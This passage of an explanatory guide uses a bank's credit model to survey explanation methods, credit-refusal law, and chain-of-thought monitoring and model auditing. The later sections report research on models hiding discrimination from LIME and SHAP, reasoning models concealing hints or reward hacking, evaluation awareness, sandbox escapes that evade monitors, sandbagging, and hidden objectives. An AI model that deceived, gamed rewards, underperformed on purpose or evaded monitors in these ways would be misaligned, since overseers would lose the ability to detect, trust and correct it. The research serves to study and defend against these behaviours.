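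The bank could also fill the gaps in either of two ways, drawing the missing values from everyone in the group or only from people who resemble the applicant in the inputs already known. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) takes the second approach, treating the model's output as an expectation given the known inputs. An input can then receive points even if the model ignores it. If people in one district miss more payments, learning that an applicant lives there raises her expected risk, even though the model doesn't use addresses. This would mislead an investigator who wanted to know whether the model used them. Drawing from everyone avoids this problem but creates unrealistic applicants, such as someone with an income of €12,000 and a mortgage of €600,000.

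The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three inputs have eight combinations and 20 have more than a million, so most programs use a sample. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* notes that the general version of SHAP saves computation by assuming that the inputs are independent, which income and debt seldom are. A faster version exists for models built from decision trees, such as the bank's new one.

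### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes the smallest change to the applicant's file that would have altered the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for people who want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The program searches for an altered file x′ that minimises:

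λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the model's output for the altered file is close to the desired output y′, and the distance *d* is small when the altered file is close to the real one. The program raises λ until the decision changes.

The bank's old scorecard makes it easy to check the results by hand. An applicant who earned €28,000, owed €12,000 and had missed one payment scored 1 point and needed 2. She would have passed if she had owed just over €2,000 less, or earned just over €12,000 more, or not missed the payment. To decide which change is smallest, the program must measure euros and payments in a common unit. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much the input typically varies between people. If debts typically vary by €5,000 and incomes by €8,000, the change in debt is about 0.4 units and the change in income about 1.5.

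The applicant can act on this advice, since she may be able to pay off €2,000 but can't undo a missed payment. But the bank would have told her about her debt, which lost her 1 point, but not about the missed payment, which lost her 2. If the credit record was wrong and she never missed a payment, the letter would give her no reason to check it. The advice also expires if the bank retrains its model before she reapplies.

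### American rules on credit refusals

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. A lender can't just reply that the applicant's score was too low.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars about how this applies to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders must give reasons for credit decisions even when they base them on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders may tick a reason on the bureau's sample form only if it is the specific, accurate one.

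The bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It also said that much of its past guidance went beyond the law, but it didn't single out either AI circular, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". According to the law firm Steptoe, the bureau withdrew a further statement on fair lending in January 2026. The law and Regulation B still require specific reasons, because in the circulars the bureau had only explained how it read them. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice for lawyers on using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

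SHAP suits this rule fairly well. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender find its reasons by looking for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. SHAP makes the same kind of comparison for models that don't have separate points for each factor. However, the choice of group can change the reasons given for the same refusal. LIME could produce a list of reasons too, but the bank would have trouble calling them specific and accurate if a second run changed their order. A single counterfactual isn't enough, because it can leave out a principal reason, as it did with the missed payment.

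### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and Article 86

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good. It refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

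In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement. But the Austrian court hearing the case could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The Court of Justice found Austria's general rule that trade secrets come first unlawful.

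The judges came close to recommending counterfactuals. The other methods have more difficulty meeting the requirement expressed by the word "actually". LIME's weights come from a formula that the bank never used to make decisions. SHAP's figures come from the bank's model, but a list of them would probably fail the intelligibility test unless the bank explained the comparison in plain words.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Where an employee genuinely makes the decision, Article 86 of the AI Act may help instead. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal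 or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Union's amending law of July 2026 did not change it, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. But as the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the same law postponed until December 2027 the rules on which systems count as high-risk. The bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then, and an applicant could reply that the Act already lists credit scoring by name. The GDPR may also change, since the European Commission's proposal to amend it was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

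Article 86 requires the bank to explain the main elements of the decision and the role the system played in it. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals would each supply the main elements. None of them can show the system's role, which depends on what the employee saw, whether she could overrule the score and how often she does, so the bank has to describe that itself.

### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy making refusal more likely and another showed it making refusal less likely.

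The researchers then measured the disagreement by applying six methods to models trained on four datasets. The methods were LIME, SHAP and four based on *gradients*, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Two of the datasets were tables, one with seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants and one with 20 facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants.

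For a neural network trained on data about the defendants, the researchers compared how each pair of methods ranked the seven inputs. In 10 of the 15 pairs, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so an input near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods agreed more on which inputs belonged in the top five, but that is a weak test because any two lists of five from seven inputs must share at least three. The methods disagreed more on the loan applicants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

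LIME and SHAP ranked the regions of a photograph very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that ranked single pixels showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. On the bank's scorecard, raising the applicant's debt from €12,000 to €12,100 changes nothing, so a gradient method would give debt an importance of zero. SHAP would count debt as part of the reason for her result if it compared her with people who owe less. Both would be correct. But the bank sends only one letter, and the applicant doesn't know which measure it reports.

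Professionals also lack a good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies. When one of the explanations came from SHAP, people chose it 67% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide because an explanation that looks odd may be the one that reveals a fault in the model.

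According to the paper's summary, 86% of responses showed people either using arbitrary rules of thumb or not knowing what to do. This figure comes from the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules, five had no method and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. Generalising from so few people would be unwise, but the interview result of 21 out of 25 is consistent with the figure.

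One response is to train models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this and lets the developer set how much disagreement to allow. This would spare the bank some confusion, but it doesn't make the explanations faithful, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Models built to look innocent

Both LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on artificial files, which often look nothing like real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest company could exploit this to hide discrimination. Their model detects whether a file is real or artificial, much as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory tests, and discriminates only when the file is real.

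Slack and colleagues tested the idea on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The hidden rule decided every real case purely by race or, for the loans, by gender. They report that neither LIME nor SHAP flagged race or gender as an important input for any of the test cases.

A company would have to do this deliberately, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it happens by accident. A supervisor could also catch this particular fraud without any explanation method. If the model refuses every woman and approves every man, the supervisor would see it immediately in a table of approval rates. A subtler bias would be harder to find, but the bank's real decisions are better evidence than its model's behaviour on invented files.

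Researchers have worked on defences ever since, and *SHLIME* (2025) is a recent one against the same attack. An obvious approach is to make the artificial files more realistic, so that the detector has more trouble recognising them.

### Saliency maps and random weights

For images, the usual explanation is a *saliency map*, which is meant to highlight the pixels that most affected the model's output. A map that outlines a bird can look convincing without explaining why the model answered "bird", because a program that only traces edges would outline the bird too, using no information about the model.

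Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A neural network stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Replacing the weights with random numbers erases what the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change. They replaced the weights in stages, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back, and also one layer at a time.

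Some methods failed, including the popular guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when the higher layers became random. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. An engineer who relied on guided backpropagation could therefore have seen a reassuring picture of a bird even when the network no longer worked.

Later work has fixed part of this:

- *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found another method whose maps still showed a bird after several blocks of layers had become random, and modified it so that most of the bird disappeared.
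- *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights.
- *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer type of image model designed to be easier to interpret, and its maps changed a great deal.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the test. An ordinary photograph often has only one object to highlight, so a good map and a useless one can look alike. The paper's experiments used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. It highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and produced a visibly different map for the random network.

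An engineer should therefore treat a failed test as a warning about one method on one task. A pass is even weaker evidence, because a program that drew random dots would also pass.

### Explanations in a dispute

Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that these problems defeat the purpose of an explanation when the two sides want different things. The bank wants its refusal to stand, and the applicant wants to overturn it. No explanation of a black-box model is uniquely correct, so the bank can choose the method, its settings and the comparison group. In the SHAP example, it could attribute the refusal to her debt or report that her debt played no part, using accurate numbers either way. An applicant who can't examine the model can't tell that the bank had a choice. If she or a supervisor can examine it,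 they can test their suspicions directly and have little need for the bank's explanation.

Defenders of the methods reply that most uses don't involve disputes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals for developers to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. For example, in the original paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten of the students trusted the model at first, but only three did after seeing LIME's explanations, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations pointed to a flaw that developers could confirm by testing the model on huskies in snow.

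A similar argument supports recourse. The applicant can check a counterfactual by paying off €2,000 and applying again. The bank may have picked the advice that suits it best, but the advice is still useful if it turns out to be true. She would be better protected if the bank had to honour the advice for, say, a year, even if it retrained the model.

The two positions are compatible, but Bordt and colleagues are more convincing about contested refusals. A regulator could limit the bank's freedom by fixing the method and the comparison group in advance, or by requiring the bank to record both before it scores anyone. This would stop the bank from picking a convenient explanation after a complaint, though the chosen explanation still wouldn't be the only correct one. A model that people can read avoids most of this difficulty.

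### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation might also help the bank's own employees decide when to overrule the model. To do so, it has to make them reject more of the model's wrong answers without making them reject more of its right ones. Asking employees whether the explanation makes them trust the model more doesn't measure this.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether an AI's explanations help people make better decisions. People judged whether reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results. Adding explanations didn't improve the results further, and made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

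Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations do work under some conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), 731 people in five studies solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. People followed fewer of the wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. The explanation made little difference when checking took as much effort as solving the maze.

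A person can check a path drawn through a maze by seeing whether it reaches the exit, but an employee can't use a list of SHAP values to verify that a loan applicant would have defaulted. At most, she may notice that the model put a great deal of weight on something absurd.

Explanations seem to have little effect on average across many tasks. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and whether the AI supplied an explanation made no significant difference. Most such experiments use members of the public or students, but professional experience may not solve the problem. Krishna and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, which found that even data scientists misunderstood popular explanation tools and couldn't use them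 effectively to debug models.

The bank could run its own experiment, giving half its loan officers the explanation and the score and the other half only the score, then counting how many wrongful refusals each group overturns. To detect a rise in the share overturned from 30% to 40%, it would need about 350 judgements of wrongful refusals in each group. Its trial loans found only 20 people whom the model had wrongly refused over a late bill. Many officers would therefore have to judge the same 20 files, and the result might depend more on those files than on the explanations. The bank would also have to include correct refusals, because otherwise officers who overturned every refusal would appear to make no mistakes.

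## Evidence from a language model's reasoning and internals

Suppose refused applicants can write to the bank to explain their missed payments. A language model reads each letter and the applicant's file, then recommends whether an employee should reopen the case. One applicant writes that her employer paid her late. The model recommends against reopening her case, and she asks why.

The bank could try SHAP or LIME, but she would learn little from the result. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so a letter and file of 1,500 tokens amount to 1,500 inputs rather than three. Few of them mean much alone. It would not help her to know that the word "not" contributed 12 points, and deleting that word reverses the letter's claim. SHAP also divides up a single number, but this model wrote a paragraph. The bank could use the probability of the word "refuse"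 as that number, but the model may have written two pages of working first, and those pages would have influenced the probability too.

People who want to explain a language model therefore mostly use two other kinds of evidence: the model's *written reasoning*, or chain of thought, and the numbers inside the model while it processes the text.

### Plausible and faithful reasoning

The model's reasoning about the applicant's letter might be that she paid late in March and June, her letter explains only March, and the refusal should therefore stand. An employee would probably find this convincing, which makes it *plausible*. It is faithful only if the June payment led to the recommendation. The model could have produced the same paragraph if the recommendation depended on something else in the file, such as a note in which a branch manager called her difficult.

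The bank can test for this by having the model judge 200 letters twice, once unaltered and once with an added note that a manager favours refusal. Suppose the note changes 40 recommendations from "reopen" to "refuse", and the model's reasoning gives the note as a reason in 10 of those cases. The disclosure rate is then 25%. But a language model's answers can vary between runs, so the bank should run the unaltered letters again. If eight recommendations switch from "reopen" to "refuse" without the note, the note probably caused only about 32 of the 40 changes, and the disclosure rate could be as high as 10 out of 32, or 31%.

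Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models are now old, but researchers still use the method.

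*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes three types of test of a model's reasoning. In an *intervention* test, a second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and tries to detect an outside influence on the answer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) does this with exam questions that have planted answers and with requests for advice where stored information about the user could sway the recommendation. The monitor doesn't see the final answer, so it can't infer the influence from that. A *process* test checks whether the reasoning reveals the steps the model took, such as which theorems it applied. In an *outcome-property* test, the monitor predicts something about the answer, such as whether it will falsely claim that a task is complete.

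*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates the question of why a model gave an answer from the question of what steps it took. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. In the applicant's case, the reasoning could correctly record every comparison of payment dates and still omit the manager's note that changed the outcome.

If the reasoning mentions the note, the bank has a good lead. If it doesn't, that is much weaker evidence that the note had no influence. Suppose such notes sway 20% of recommendations, and the reasoning mentions the note in a quarter of those cases and no others. Finding no mention then lowers the probability that the note swayed a recommendation only from 20% to about 16% (15 out of 95). The test also covers only influences that somebody thought to plant.

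### Monitorability in late 2026

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called written reasoning a "fragile" opportunity for safety. It recommended monitoring this reasoning alongside other methods and asked developers to consider how their decisions might make it less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, has since measured changes in *monitorability*. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, using its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some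 are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

One of these properties is a model's need to write things down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about six minutes. An employee might need five minutes to judge the applicant's letter. Judging a letter differs from solving a mathematics problem, but the bank can no longer assume the model had to write out its reasons to reach a recommendation.

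Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when a researcher tells them to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

In another test, AISI instructed models to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped without an alarm in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions.

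OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes using two proxies: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Developers do most of these things to make models more capable, so they are unlikely to stop. The researchers call both proxies imperfect, since a model that can reason silently may not do so when it matters, but they expect monitoring to become harder. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our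 ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", even though the company's main bet is on such monitoring.

A model's written reasoning can still reveal misbehaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning openly showed it. AISI considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

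The reasoning an assessor reads in a test may also differ from the model's reasoning in daily use. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

### Google's accidental penalty

Models rewarded for good results in training often learn shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without doing the job. Developers can penalise the shortcuts they detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

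Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the full safety report. The run was small, and no released model came out of it. The 61% refers to how often the reasoning contained words associated with shortcuts. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start:

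| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who monitored only the words in the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused their decline in the penalized run.

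Researchers had already seen this happen with deliberate penalties. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that mild pressure on the reasoning could improve a model's behaviour, but that too much taught the model to hide its intent while still cheating. Google cites its own result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several known dangers, including accidental leaks of reasoning into grading and the fact that the same model produces both the reasoning and the answer that developers grade.

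Nearly two thirds of the shortcuts in Google's run were still visible in the reasoning at the end, so an investigator with the text would have found many of them. But if the bank's provider updates the model and admissions of relying on managers' notes drop by half, the bank can't tell from the stored reasoning whether the model is relying on the notes less or only disclosing it less. The bank needs to know whether any reward or penalty affected the reasoning during training, and it should repeat the planted-note test on every new version.

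Providers could help by publishing such information. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks monitoring into a sequence of five conditions and proposes an indicator for each. If several indicators show problems, the earliest one in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed. A bank can't produce most of this information itself.

The bank may not even have the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the access to reasoning that vendors gave their customers in May 2026. OpenAI provided summaries instead of the original text. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary written by a model, but left the reasoning out by default for some of its models. A summary can omit the one sentence about the manager's note. The bank's records should specify which kind of text they contain, so that an investigator doesn't mistake a summary for the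 original.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through dozens of layers. Each layer contains thousands of *neurons*. A neuron combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its *activation*, which is large when the incoming numbers fit a certain pattern. It multiplies its fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use.

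If one neuron responded only to late wages and another only to nationality, an assessor could check which were active when the model processed the applicant's letter. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

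The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. Two neurons are enough for three concepts:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Late wages | 1 | 0 |
| Nationality | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recipes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither neuron stands for anything in particular, but each pair of numbers identifies one concept, provided that only one is present at a time. Researchers call such a combination a *feature*. To find features in a real model, they train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*. It converts the activations *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Training minimises:

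‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ |fᵢ|

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that only a few features describe any piece of text. Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. They can check the name by artificially activating the feature and seeing whether the model's output changes as expected, which Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* calls steering.

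The results depend on the analyst's settings, as they do with LIME. Anthropic found that asking for more features gives a finer picture of the same model. The autoencoder also never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and the part it loses could matter. Analysts often can't tell from its usual summary scores whether a feature reflects something the model learned, so a careful analyst would compare the results with those from a network with random weights.

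### The return to neurons

Researchers have recently begun to doubt that they needed the second network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a neuron-based description can be as sparse as one from an autoencoder. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the old image model's last layer were interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the design, without more data or a larger model, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. He calls this a working hypothesis.

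Some of the best evidence came from Anthropic in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it contributed the name "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread over many neurons, and they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong.

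A model can be hard to interpret even if each of its neurons has a clear description, because it may use too many of them at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the most active neurons in one model and switched off the rest. With 320 of 4,096 neurons left in the parts they tested, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. An assessor explaining a recommendation from a large model would therefore have many more neurons to read for every token.

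Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full account of how models function. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding out why it happened. This is partly because of growing doubt about models' written reasoning. The change seems sensible, since investigators can answer a narrow question about one incident without understanding the whole model, but assessors are unlikely to get a complete explanation soon.

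### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known test of whether auditors can find a problem inside a model is an Anthropic exercise from 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to get high scores by exploiting flaws in *reward models*, the programs that grade answers during training. They trained it on made-up documents describing 52 such flaws, all invented. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to admit its objective.

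Four teams who knew none of this had three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three of them had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

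The fourth team probably failed because it had less access, but it was the only team in that position, so skill or luck could also explain the result. The other three teams had the training data, so their success doesn't show what internal methods can do alone. Every team examined the same flawed model, so the exercise couldn't measure how often auditors wrongly report a problem in a sound one.

In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse than they could on tests, and another group tried but failed to reliably identify which ones. Giving the models a little extra training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been holding back, which could have led to false accusations.

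Later work replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which let researchers repeat an audit many times. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an agent on the model with the hidden objective. The agent found the objective in 13% of its investigations, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. The auditing agent did best with tools that asked the model many varied questions. Tools for examining the internals sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's success. Models that learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from examples. The 2025 exercise relied partly on invented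 documents, so it may have been easier than a real case.

Examining neurons may improve these results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models by comparing their neurons with those of the same models before the extra training. This method requires both versions of the model, and the bank has neither. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

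### What an assessor could sign

An assessor at the bank could sign a report on the planted-note test. It would give the model version, the number of letters, how many recommendations the note changed beyond what chance would explain, and how many times the reasoning disclosed the note's influence. Anyone with the same version could repeat the test.

She should not sign a statement that the model ignored an applicant's nationality just because its reasoning doesn't mention it. She can test whether nationality matters by changing it in 300 randomly chosen files and counting the recommendations that change. If she finds no changes after allowing for random variation, she can report with 95% confidence that changing nationality in this way alters fewer than 1% of recommendations. She doesn't need the model's reasoning or internals for this test, because she already knows which influence to look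 for. They are more useful for finding influences nobody has thought of, which she should then confirm with a similar test.

An assessor who works for the provider might have access to the model's internals and training data, and could be asked to certify that the model has no hidden objective. Nobody can responsibly certify that today. Suppose she initially puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10%, and her method finds hidden objectives 13% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If her investigation finds nothing, the chance is still 8.8%. With a method that succeeds 42% of the time, it is 6.1%. She could instead sign a description of what she examined, for how long and with what access, as long as she included how often the same method had found objectives planted by researchers.

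The applicant still has no answer. The bank shouldn't send her the model's reasoning as an explanation of why it refused her, since it doesn't know whether that reasoning is faithful. An employee could read the letter she sent and the file, judge whether the late wages change the decision, and write down why.

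## How an audit trail is built and protected

Suppose the employee reads the applicant's letter about her late wages, decides that the refusal should stand, and writes down why. If the applicant appeals in October, the note will help only if someone can still find it, connect it to the right application and show that nobody rewrote it after the appeal arrived. An audit trail should make all three possible.

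### Three kinds of record

A complete trail contains three kinds of record, which different people at the bank and its provider usually keep:

- *Development history* covers how the model came about, including which loans the provider trained it on, with what settings, and how it did in tests.
- *Operating logs* cover what the model did in use, including the inputs, the score, and the version and cutoff at that moment.
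- *Human decisions* include who approved the model, who moved the cutoff, and who allowed an exception to the bank's own rules, known as a *waiver*.

Engineers' tools automatically collect much of the development history and the operating logs, but human decisions tend to end up in emails and minutes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To find out which version of the chatbot she used and who had approved it, the bank would typically have to search experiment records, configuration files and email threads, then work out the order of events.

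The provider may also give the bank a *model card*, a short document that describes a model's purpose, test results and known limits. The card is useful to someone deciding whether to buy the model, but it describes the model only as it was at the time of writing. Suppose the card dates from January, the bank raises the cutoff from 1 point to 2 on 10 March, and on 12 March it refuses an applicant who has 1 point. She couldn't learn from the card, however accurate it was, that she would have got the loan three days earlier, or who changed the cutoff. If the bank rewrote the card after every change and kept all the old versions with dates and names, it would be keeping an audit trail by hand.

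### Capture, store and use

Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail for language models, but most of it would suit the bank's scorecard too. It has three layers.

The *capture* layer consists of small programs, called emitters, that engineers attach to the tools they already use. When a training run ends or a new version goes live, an emitter writes an event in a standard format. People record decisions through a form, as one of three types of event. An *approval* authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A *risk waiver* permits a departure from a standard control, for a limited time or purpose. In an *attestation*, someone vouches that a statement is true, for example that the bank has a licence for its data. Each of these events records who is responsible, the reason, what it applies to, and any supporting documents.

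The *store* layer adds each event to the end of a file or database and makes later changes detectable. The *use* layer lets auditors search the events, compare two versions of a model, check that the trail is intact and export part of it. The organisation can also log those exports to keep track of who looked at which evidence.

Because approvals are recorded in the same sequence as technical events, software can check one against the other. A bank could require an approval to be recorded before any new version goes live, and a program could find every release that broke the rule. If the approvals were in an email archive, someone would have to match them to releases by hand.

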